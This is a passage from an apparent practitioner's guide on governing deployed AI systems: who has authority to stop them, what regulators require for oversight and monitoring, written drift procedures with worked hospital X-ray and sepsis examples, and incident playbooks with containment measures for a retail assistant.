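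Authority to stop the system without asking permission is harder to grant, because an unnecessary stop also costs money. Suppose the engineer sees the 10:00 alert but can't reach the owner for half an hour. About 15 customers will ask about returns in that time. At £20 for each wrong answer, waiting costs customers £300 if the alert is real. If staff can answer the same questions for £4 each, stopping the assistant from answering them costs £60 whether the alert is real or not. The engineer should therefore stop the assistant's returns answers if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the alert is real.

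Switching off a hospital model that warns of sepsis removes correct warnings along with false ones. The owner of such a system should therefore decide beforehand what evidence justifies a stop and what staff will do without the model. Restarting can usually wait for the owner's approval, since restarting too early repeats the harm.

### Three roles during an incident

The owner, the on-call engineer and the incident commander have different jobs, even when one person does two of them. The owner is accountable for the system all year and decides which faults are tolerable, how much to spend on monitoring and whether the system should exist. The owner need not be technical. The head of support is a better owner for the retailer's assistant than an engineer would be, because she knows how a wrong answer about returns affects a customer.

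The on-call engineer receives alerts for a shift or a week, checks whether they are real and starts the response. An engineer on a shared rota may cover thirty systems and know only a few of them well, so each system's inventory entry has to be good enough for someone who doesn't know the system to use at night.

The incident commander directs one response and gives up the role when it ends. While others look for the cause, the commander keeps track of who is doing what, decides what happens next and makes sure somebody tells the owner and the support desk. On Monday the retailer's on-call engineer was also the commander, which was fine for a fault with one obvious remedy. In a longer incident, however, an engineer absorbed in the logs may forget that the assistant is still answering customers. Knight's staff made a similar mistake when they tried to repair a program while it was still trading.

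### Who takes the model offline

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework sets out responsibilities in a table with four labels. The responsible person does the work, the accountable person has the final say, and others are consulted for their expertise or informed of what happens.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
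| Investigate the fault | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate externally | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the review afterwards | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

In the table, the incident commander decides whether to take a model offline and the engineer carries out the decision. This suits an emergency, because the person with the best view of the incident doesn't need to find an executive first. Consulting lawyers could cause delay, however, since the table leaves open whether this has to happen before the stop. An organisation that adopts the table should let the commander stop the system first and consult the lawyers afterwards.

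The table also has no column for the system's owner, although the framework's inventory lists one. It makes the commander accountable for declaring an incident, which works only if a commander is already on duty. At the retailer, the owner appointed the commander after declaring the incident, so at 10:15 on Monday there would have been no commander to declare it. The Coalition for Secure AI offers the table as an example for organisations to adapt, and elsewhere recommends clarifying who has authority to disable a system or roll it back.

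The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics, written for state agencies, gives the AI system's owner the decision to stop it. Staff who suspect an incident report it to the owner immediately. Within the first hour, the owner should, if possible, stop a system that is causing material harm to citizens, for example by wrongly denying benefits. The owner then sets the severity level and tells management. This order suggests that the owner doesn't need permission to stop the system, though stating this explicitly would make the template safer.

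The Virginia arrangement gives the decision to someone who understands the service and will remain accountable for it after the incident. But it depends heavily on that one person. The template has no deputy, so an agency could lose the whole first hour if the owner can't be reached. The template also gives the agency's information security officer the job of implementing containment measures, and mentions an "incident leader" without defining the role. In the confusion, each of these people could assume that another was stopping the system.

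The two approaches partly reflect different purposes. The Coalition for Secure AI writes mainly for security teams, who often have a commander on duty around the clock, while a state agency may have a benefits manager and no such team. Neither document gives evidence that its arrangement works faster. It would be sensible for most deployers to let anyone named in the inventory entry stop the system, so that nobody has to work out who outranks whom while the harm continues, and to require whoever stops it to tell the others straight away.

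### When provider and deployer each hold half

A deployer that rents its model can name an owner and still lack much of what that owner needs. The evidence and the controls are usually split between the two organisations:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Changes to the model, faults in the serving layer, reports from other customers | Its own prompt and documents, customers' conversations, complaints |
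| Controls | Repair the model or restore an earlier version | Switch off the assistant, change the prompt, move to another model |

Suppose a provider updates its model, and a pharmacy's assistant starts leaving out warnings about driving while taking a medicine. The pharmacy can see that the warnings are missing but doesn't know the model has changed, so its engineers may spend days examining their own prompt. The provider never looks at the pharmacy's answers, and its dashboards look normal because most customers are happy with the new version.

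The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for standard safeguards, the soundness of the base model and the security of the servers. It makes deployers responsible for prompts, filtering in their own application and detecting incidents. Because detection is the deployer's job, a deployer can't rely on the provider to notice a problem, even one the provider caused.

The framework also calls for contracts that define each side's role in an incident. The pharmacy would benefit from terms that guarantee a contact who answers at night, notice before the model changes, and a minimum period for keeping the provider's logs. If the provider deletes its logs after a month and the first complaint arrives after two, the evidence is gone. The pharmacy should also store its own prompts and the exact answers its customers received. A language model may answer the same question differently the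 next time, so the engineers can't count on reproducing the fault.

A small deployer's weak bargaining power limits how much of this it can get. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its 2026 guidance that even large banks may not receive the code, data or methods behind a vendor's model, but it still treats checking the model's results as sound practice. The two providers that declined to explain suspected changes to their models left their customers with little information to act on.

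However, the deployer controls the stop and shouldn't wait for the provider before using it. Virginia's template gets this order right, since the owner can stop a harmful system within the first hour and contacting the vendor comes in the next stage, which has a four-hour limit.

### What the rules require

US bank guidance was once more explicit about ownership than it is now. The 2011 version, known as SR 11-7, described a model owner with ultimate accountability for a model's use and performance, and said that control staff should have authority to restrict the model's use. The April 2026 guidance that replaced it describes no such owner in its section on roles, and recommends only clear accountability and named individuals for key activities. The 2011 inventory also included recently retired models, while the new one covers models under development or in use, so a bank that followed the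 new wording exactly could omit a retired system like Power Peg from its inventory.

The new text keeps the idea of effective challenge, in which independent experts examine a model critically. The Federal Reserve says these experts need enough standing and influence in the organisation to bring about changes. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, but supervisors can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

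UK regulators expect the named owner to be more senior. *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, sets out five principles for managing model risk. They took effect in May 2024 for firms with approval to calculate their capital requirements using internal models. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) explains that these firms need a model inventory, and that their boards should approve the model risk policy and appoint an accountable individual. According to the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the PRA's consultation proposed giving responsibility for the overall framework to the most appropriate holder of a Senior Management Function, a senior post for which regulators approve each holder.

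Unlike the US guidance, SS1/23 does not exempt new kinds of AI. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describes its expectations as applying to all model types. Vivian Lagan of Grant Thornton reports in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* (2026) that the PRA brought models used in stress tests under the same principles in April 2026. But a bank could meet the regulator's wish for a senior manager accountable for the whole framework without having an owner for each system, and might then have nobody on call for its fraud detector on a Sunday.

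NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which any organisation can use, comes closest to a duty to stop a failing system. It recommends documented roles, an inventory of AI systems, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It also recommends assigning responsibility for overriding or deactivating systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides who holds that responsibility and how quickly to respond.

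The EU AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, dividing the work between provider and deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

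The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Deployers must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 leaves them free to organise their own staff, so it doesn't require a deputy, a rota or a time limit for stopping the system.

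None of these duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules, came into force on 27 July 2026. Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The retailer's assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its owner would probably have no such duties even then.

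### How many organisations could stop a system

Surveys suggest that many organisations haven't settled who is responsible for an AI system or how quickly they could stop it. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields. When asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought it would take longer. When asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology, and 13% the head of information security, while 20% did not know.

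European respondents did slightly worse, according to ISACA. 59% were unsure how quickly they could stop a system, and 21% were confident they could do so within half an hour. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) reports that, in the full results, 39% of respondents worldwide did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down a system.

These figures measure what respondents know, which may differ from what their organisations can do. A privacy specialist may not know how to stop the fraud detector even though the engineer on call could do it in a minute. The 32% who said an hour or less may also be too optimistic, since the poll did not test their estimates. Even an hour can be slow, since it would mean 30 more wrong answers at the retailer, and Knight's entire disaster took 45 minutes.

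UK financial firms appear better prepared, at least formally. The vendor GLACIS (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Financial Conduct Authority in which 84% of firms had an individual accountable for their approach to AI. The question concerned each firm's overall approach, so the result doesn't show how many of those firms could name an owner for each system, and the ISACA poll didn't cover that either. A comment ISACA published with its results suggests a better test, which is whether an organisation can quickly say who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast.

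### Blame without control

Naming an owner can make things worse if nothing else changes. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

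Ben Green raised a related objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do further damage by making flawed algorithms look acceptable because a human is supposedly checking the results. Before an agency puts an algorithm into use, Green would require the agency to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

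This could happen at the retailer. Suppose the head of support owns the assistant, but the marketing director has to approve any change to the website, and the finance team has refused to pay for a monitor. The outdated returns answer runs for two weeks and reaches 4,200 customers. The head of support gets the blame because her name is in the inventory, even though she couldn't have seen the fault or stopped it.

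The EU rules partly anticipate the problem. The Act's recital on human oversight, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. But *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that if a system causes harm, the overseer's adherence to the provider's instructions will matter, so an overseer without time to read a long manual would be in a poor position.

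The best reply to Elish is that a named owner must also have authority, time and training, and an organisation can check whether they do. Authority means the owner can stop the system today and won't suffer for it if the alert turns out to be false. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends blameless reviews after incidents. These should also cover unnecessary stops, or people will hesitate next time. Time is easy to overlook, but a manager who has two hours a week for 20 systems can give each one only six minutes. Training should include reading real examples of wrong answers and using the stop control before an emergency.

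This reply is less convincing against Green, because training and authority don't make people good at spotting errors in a stream of plausible outputs. His objection applies most strongly to someone who must approve each benefit decision or loan. An owner has the more manageable task of deciding whether to stop a whole system, using evidence from monitors, samples and complaints. But the owner depends on that evidence, and can't fairly be held accountable for faults the organisation chose not to monitor.

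The head of support should therefore be able to refuse the role, or accept it with her objections on record. If she has asked for a monitor and the finance team has said no, the inventory should show who made that decision.

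## Written procedures for drift

An owner with good evidence that a model is slowly getting worse still has to decide what to do about it. Drift is usually slow enough to investigate, but the owner may also put off the decision or retrain the model out of habit. To prevent this, the team writes its drift procedure in advance. Amazon Web Services' guide *MLOPS01-BP03 Monitor model adherence to business requirements* lists the lack of a clear action plan for drift as a common monitoring mistake.

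### What to write down beforehand

Suppose a hospital has built a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' queue. A radiologist reads every image within a day, flagged or not, so correct answers arrive quickly. The hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays a week, and about 40 of them show a collapsed lung. Its procedure might begin like this:

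| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | Head of radiology; lead radiographer |
| Baseline | Eight weeks before launch: 16,000 images, 5% flagged, 90% of cases caught, 36% of flags right |
| Measures | Share of images flagged, cases caught and flags that were right, each week, by site and type of machine |
| Warning threshold | Fewer than 4% or more than 6% of images flagged in a week |
| Action threshold | More than 6.5% flagged in a week, or fewer than 85% of cases caught over four weeks |
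| Deadlines | Check monitor and data in 2 working days, compare groups in 5, decide in 5 weeks, have a tested change in use in 10 weeks |
| Changes the owner may make | Move the cut-off for flagging, separately for each type of machine; return to an earlier version; switch the model off |
| Changes the hospital's AI committee must approve | Retraining; retirement |
| Evidence for any change | Four weeks of images that played no part in choosing it, with at least 85% of cases caught and at most 6% of images flagged |

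An analyst checks each warning, while crossing the action threshold starts the full investigation and its deadlines. With 2,000 images a week, a stable model would cross one of the warning limits by chance about twice a year, which a busy department can tolerate.

The hospital collected the baseline by running the model with its flags hidden from staff. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) suggests this for any model that moves to a new clinical setting. AWS also recommends regular reviews even when no alert has fired, since performance can decline slowly without crossing any alert threshold.

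The drift thresholds will need revising. Jönsson and colleagues treat the thresholds for releasing an AI application as provisional because the application's value becomes clear only in real use, and drift thresholds should be treated the same way. The owner should revise them on a fixed date rather than during an investigation, when it is too tempting to move the limit until the alert goes away.

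### Working through an alert

One Monday the hospital replaces its portable X-ray machines, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move. That week the model flags 140 of the 2,000 images, or 7%.

The analyst first confirms that the monitor's count is correct by recounting the flags from the raw logs. She also finds that the week had a normal number of images and that nobody has moved the cut-off.

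She then checks for a broken data pipeline by comparing some of the images the model received with the originals on the machines. This check can save months of work. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate. The cause was a switch in record software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Changing the data input let the model work with both products. In this case, she finds that the X-ray files are intact. If they had been damaged in a similar way, the hospital would have repaired the connection, confirmed that the flagged share had returned to 5%, and closed the case.

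Next she compares groups:

| Machines | Images a week | Flagged before | Flagged now | Correct flags before | Correct flags now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1,600 | 80 | 80 | 29 | 29 |
| Portable | 400 | 20 | 60 | 7 | 7 |

The hospital-wide rise of two percentage points comes entirely from the portable machines, where the flagged share has tripled. She also checks the age, sex and ward of these patients, in case the hospital has started X-raying a different group.

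The analyst uses the radiologists' reports to check whether accuracy has suffered. False flags on portable images have risen from 13 to 53 a week, and each one pushes another patient's image back in the queue. Missed cases are harder to judge because only about eight portable images a week show a collapsed lung. She waits until she has four weeks of data, with 32 cases, and finds that the model caught 28, which is close to the baseline.

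Each of these checks takes more work than the one before and depends on it. For example, measuring accuracy on damaged images would be a poor test of the model.

Deadlines have to allow for this wait. Under Virginia ODGA's template, an incident begins when output quality falls below an agency's accuracy threshold, and the agency has five working days to investigate and ten to fix the problem. In ten working days the hospital would see only about 16 portable cases. An agency that gathered evidence this slowly would have to stop the system or limit its use in the meantime.

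### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | The inputs have changed but accuracy hasn't | Nobody sets a date to look again |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks cases well but its probabilities are too high or too low | A correction for everyone hides a fault in one group |
| Move the cut-off | The ranking is sound but the model flags too many or too few | Fewer false alarms can mean more missed cases |
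| Roll back | The trouble began with a change to the system | The old version may be out of date too |
| Retrain | The link between inputs and answers has changed, and reliable recent answers exist | The model learns the faults in the new data |
| Retire | Nothing else meets the required standard, or the need has gone | Staff lose a tool they rely on |

Recalibration corrects the probabilities and leaves the ranking of patients alone. If a disease becomes more common but looks the same in the data, the correction is:

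new odds = old odds × (odds of the disease now ÷ odds of the disease before)

If the disease rises from 5% of patients to 10%, its odds rise from 0.053 to 0.111, so the team multiplies every patient's odds by 2.11. For a patient the model previously gave a 20% risk, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.53, which is a risk of 35%. The formula fails if the disease now presents differently in patients, in which case the team needs new training data or a new model.

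The X-ray model hasn't changed, so a rollback would do nothing, and 32 cases are too few for retraining. Scores for images from the new machines have all risen, but the model still ranks most of the true cases near the top. The owner therefore considers a higher cut-off for portable images. Recalibrating those scores would have the same effect, because the hospital uses them only to decide which images to flag. On the stored scores from the first four weeks, raising the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.45 would have reduced the flags from 240 to 84 and still caught the same 28 cases.

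That result is biased in favour of the new cut-off, because the analyst chose 0.45 using the same images. She runs the new cut-off silently for another four weeks while the old one stays in use. The new cut-off flags 90 of 1,600 portable images (5.6%) and catches 28 of 32 cases (88%), which meets both criteria.

With only 32 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 95%. Estimating it to within about five percentage points would take 160 cases, or 20 weeks of data. The owner accepts the change because a radiologist will still read any missed image within a day, and she sets a date to check again. A model without that protection would need stronger evidence before release.

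### When retraining makes matters worse

A retrained model learns whatever is in the recent data, including mistakes and changes in paperwork. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement gives an example from US hospitals. After the government's Medicare agency introduced new billing codes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. Recorded sepsis on admission rose 3.8-fold, and reported deaths among these patients fell. A model retrained on those records would have learned the new billing habits. The supplement recommends defining the disease by clinical signs that don't depend on billing.

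Retraining a model on fresh data can also preserve a shortcut it learned earlier. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a sepsis model that learns from doctors' orders for lactate, a blood test. Doctors often order the test when they already suspect sepsis, so the order itself predicts the diagnosis until a new policy makes the test more common. Retraining would adjust the model to the new policy, but the model would still be learning from doctors' suspicions.

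Drift is hardest to handle when a model changes the outcomes it later learns from. Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days, and nurses phone everyone with a risk of at least 30%. Among 100 patients with a 40% risk, 40 would return without a call. The calls halve that to 20. An accuracy monitor now shows more false alarms because the calls are working. If the team retrains the model on the new records, it gives similar patients a 20% risk, the nurses stop calling them, and 40 out of 100 return.

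Besides recording who received a call, the hospital needs to compare them with patients at similar risk who didn't. If the nurses can't reach everybody, they can phone a random selection of the flagged patients, and the team can use the rest for comparison. Withholding calls when the nurses have time to make them is much harder to justify. Lenders have a related problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. This problem mostly doesn't arise with the X-ray model because a radiologist reads every image.

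### The sepsis model at Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported that the model was producing too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts. According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the alerts were spurious. Recalibrating the model would have been a poor choice, because COVID-19 was a new cause of fever and the hospital had only a few weeks of data on it.

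Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether alerts from the same model had increased elsewhere. They compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

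Some of that rise came from the hospitals cancelling routine surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average, and not from a faulty model. If the missing patients were all people who would never have triggered alerts, the original 953 alerts among the 6,634 remaining patients would have produced an alert rate of 14%. The other alerts could have been false or come from people seriously ill with COVID-19. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures show that staff had extra work but not that the alerts were wrong. They add that even correct alerts may have been unhelpful, because the hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

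The nurses also seem to have been quick to report the problem, judging by the weekly figures. Before the pandemic, the share of patients triggering alerts stayed between 9% and 10%. It was 11% in the second week after the first case and 15% in the third. A monitor set to flag a share above 12% would have done so at the end of the third week, at most about a week before Michigan's pause. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report such problems and telling them what happened to each report, so that they keep reporting.

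The baseline for a drift procedure has to show that the model was good enough locally to begin with. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that an outside test of the Epic model at a large academic centre later found it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of hospital stays. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the data came from Michigan's own patients in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. A monitor that compared 2019 with 2018 might have found no drift, and bringing the alert rate back to 9% in 2020 would have restored a model that missed most cases.

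Most clinical drift is slower. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* followed a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and used on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010. Few doctors would notice a change of that size. The study also tested a method that adapts a model using recent patients' records without their diagnoses. The adapted model missed about as many cases as one simply trained on records up to 2016.

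### Change plans that the FDA approves in advance

A company that sells medical devices in the US generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for a model that needs regular retraining. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes together with the device, and the company can then make them without a new submission each time.

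The FDA's December 2024 guidance describes a change control plan with three parts. The first lists the specific changes the company plans to make. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the company will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks set in advance. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. Test data must stay separate from training data and should generally come from different sites.

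If a company sold the X-ray model, its plan could cover retraining it on images from new portable machines, as long as each version caught at least 85% of cases at hospitals that had supplied no training images. The plan could not cover retraining it to detect broken ribs, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use. The company would also have to specify whether software or people make each update, and whether every hospital gets the same version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests clear limits on them.

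A company that released a version that failed its tests would depart from the plan, and the FDA can take legal action, including seizure. Deciding not to make a planned change does not breach the plan. The plan permits a company to fix a drifting model, but any duty to do so comes from other rules.

The FDA has authorised predetermined change control plans in all three of its main routes to market for devices, according to Healthcare Dive. The agency issued final guidance on the plans on 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). That version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), is current and keeps the three parts.

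### The monitoring plan in the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, including data that deployers may supply, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

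The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. A company that already monitors its products under other EU laws can add the AI duties to its existing plan, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* summary. The article sets no thresholds or order of decisions, so a provider could formally comply with a plan to collect a lot of data without assigning anyone to act on it.

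The Commission was going to impose a standard template. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

Article 72's starting date is confusing because the amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 but not Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats it as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. Even so, Article 72, like the reporting duty in Article 73, probably has little practical force until the postponed requirements apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also reports that in the summer of 2026 several countries had still not appointed the authorities needed for enforcement.

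Older systems may remain exempt for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly, so a bank with an old credit model would have a reason to describe its next retraining as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Prompts and suppliers' versions

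A deployer that rents a language model often can't retrain it, so the permitted changes are to edit the prompt or documents, move to another version or supplier, or stop answering questions on a subject. The baseline has to include everything that shapes an answer: the exact prompt, the model version, the settings, the date of the search index, and the version of any grader. Without that list, the team can't tell what changed when answers get worse.

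Sometimes two changes cause trouble only together. Suppose a pharmacy edits its prompt in the same week that its supplier updates the model, and customers stop seeing warnings about driving. The team runs 200 test questions through all four combinations and counts the answers that include the warning:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 98% | 96% |
| New prompt | 97% | 71% |

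Either change alone would have passed a test. Restoring the old prompt fixes most of the problem, and the pharmacy can do that itself.

The team should therefore treat a prompt edit like a new version of a model, with a named reviewer, a test and a saved copy of the old text. Urgent edits need the same steps. Virginia ODGA's template lists changing the prompt among the steps for the first four hours of an incident, but includes no test of the new wording. Running a few hundred stored questions through the new prompt usually takes minutes, and could catch an edit that fixes one answer but makes others worse.

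When a supplier announces that it will withdraw a version, the withdrawal date becomes a deadline in the procedure. Suppose the retailer has 60 days to move its assistant to a new model, and it tests both versions on the same 500 questions. The old version answers 480 correctly and the new one 485. The new version fixes the old version's 20 errors but makes 15 new ones, nine of them about returns of faulty electrical goods. A rule based on the average score would allow the release, but a rule that allows at most two new errors in any subject would stop it.

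The team then edits the prompt and reruns all 500 questions, since the edit may break answers that were right before. If the new model still fails a week before the deadline, the retailer can send questions about faulty goods to staff or move to another supplier's model that it has already tested. After day 60, the retailer can no longer go back to the old version.

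## Incident playbooks and ways to contain a failure

The hospital could spend ten weeks adjusting its X-ray model because a radiologist still read every image within a day. If an assistant tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe, the organisation needs to respond within minutes. A playbook sets out that response in advance and puts containing the failure before finding its cause.

### The parts of a playbook

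The Coalition for Secure AI gives a playbook six parts. The retailer's playbook for dangerous answers might fill them in like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of incident | The assistant gives an answer that could injure someone, such as calling a recalled heater safe |
| Detection | The grader flags a product-safety answer, or one customer or member of staff reports one |
| Triage and severity | One credible case is level 1. Page the engineer and the owner. Don't wait for a second case or a cause |
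| Containment | 1. Within five minutes, send all product-safety questions to staff. 2. Ask the live assistant three stored questions about recalled products. 3. If it answers any of them itself, switch off the whole assistant. 4. Save the conversation, prompt, model version and search index |
| Repair and recovery | Correct the cause. Run 200 stored safety questions and allow no dangerous answers. The owner then reopens the subject to 10% of customers for a day, while staff read every answer |
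| Communication | Tell the support desk at once. Search the logs for everyone who received a dangerous answer, and phone them within two hours using the approved script |

The engineer tests the live assistant because a settings page can show a change before it takes effect. If the test fails, the playbook specifies the next step, so nobody has to argue for stopping the assistant completely during the incident.

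The Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying the evidence before containment. That makes sense if a containment step would destroy evidence, as clearing an assistant's memory does. Redirecting questions doesn't destroy evidence, and at 300 conversations an hour, taking ten minutes to copy it first would let the faulty assistant handle another 50 conversations. The retailer's playbook therefore puts containment first.

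The Coalition for Secure AI publishes six sample playbooks, all for attacks, such as someone corrupting a model's training data. It advises organisations to maintain playbooks for drift and bias too, but they will have to write those themselves.

### How the phases follow NIST's guide

The Coalition for Secure AI bases its phases on NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61r3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The guide divides the work into six functions, three of which (Govern, Identify and Protect) cover preparation. For an AI system, the coalition's examples of preparation include deciding who may put a new model into use, listing models and prompts, and filtering inputs and outputs.

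The other three functions cover the incident itself. In the heater case, the grader's flag belongs to Detect, redirecting questions and phoning customers belong to Respond, and the tests before reopening belong to Recover.

NIST's previous edition, from 2012, had four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were fairly rare then and usually over in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. For this reason, teams should often share lessons as soon as they find them. If the retailer's engineer discovers that the faulty index also supplies the phone team's assistant, the engineer should tell that team immediately rather than wait for a review a fortnight later. The Coalition for Secure AI still arranges its detailed workflow under the four older phases, so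 readers will see both versions.

The NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues doesn't provide a playbook to copy, because detailed procedures change too often and vary too much between organisations. It defines an incident as a threat to the security of information or systems, or a breach of law or policy. An outdated answer about returns probably wouldn't qualify, so a deployer has to extend the definition to cover harmful malfunctions.

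### Playbooks that software can run

Most playbooks are documents for people. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a specification from a standards body, defines a format that software can read as well. A playbook in this format is a chain of steps, each of which names the step that follows. The retailer's first containment step might look like this, with shortened identifiers:

```json
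"action--redirect-safety": {
  "type": "action",
  "name": "Send product-safety questions to staff",
  "commands": [{
    "type": "manual",
    "command": "Set product safety to staff only"
  }],
  "on_success": "action--test-assistant",
  "on_failure": "action--stop-assistant"
}
```

A person carries out a "manual" command. If the retailer replaced that command with a script, software could make the change. Other types of step run several actions at once, choose between branches, repeat an action or call another playbook.

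According to *Executable playbooks*, guidance from the open-source security project COSSAS, the tool that runs a step determines what counts as success. A script meant to turn off an assistant might report success because the settings page accepted the change, even though the assistant is still answering. The separate test of the live assistant is therefore as necessary when a machine runs the playbook as when a person does.

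The format distinguishes mitigation, which limits harm until a repair is possible, from remediation, which is the repair. Teams usually reverse a mitigation after the repair, so the playbook should include a step for doing so. Otherwise the retailer's staff may still be answering every safety question a month later.

OASIS lets only a playbook's creator issue new versions under the same identifier. Anyone else who edits the playbook must give the copy a new identifier, which helps responders tell the approved playbook from a colleague's draft. Sharing playbooks between organisations is harder, since most need changes before they work elsewhere. Some of the Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbooks use a "decision" step that is missing from the coalition's list of CACAO step types, so software that follows the standard strictly may reject them.

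### Seven ways to contain a failure

The retailer can intervene in several ways without switching everything off. The times below are rough estimates for an online assistant whose controls are ready and whose staff have the authority to use them:

| Measure | Takes effect | Cost to users | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter | In minutes | Loses some good answers | Bad answers already given |
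| Human approval | From the next action | Waits for staff | Actions already taken |
| Disable a tool | From the next use of the tool | Loses one function | Tasks left half finished |
| Rate limit | In seconds or minutes | Queues and refusals | Harm done below the limit |
| Fallback model | In minutes, if already tested | Different or weaker answers | The first model's answers and actions |
| Rollback | In minutes, if the old version is ready | Loses recent improvements | Changes made in other systems |
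| Full stop | In seconds or minutes | Loses the whole service | Any harm already done |

Filters are useful when the bad answers have something distinctive in common. On the Monday of the returns policy incident, a filter could have blocked every answer containing "60 days", but it would also have blocked correct answers about a 60-day guarantee and missed outdated answers that said "two months". For the recalled heater, where one missed answer could injure someone, it is safer to send all questions about the heater to staff.

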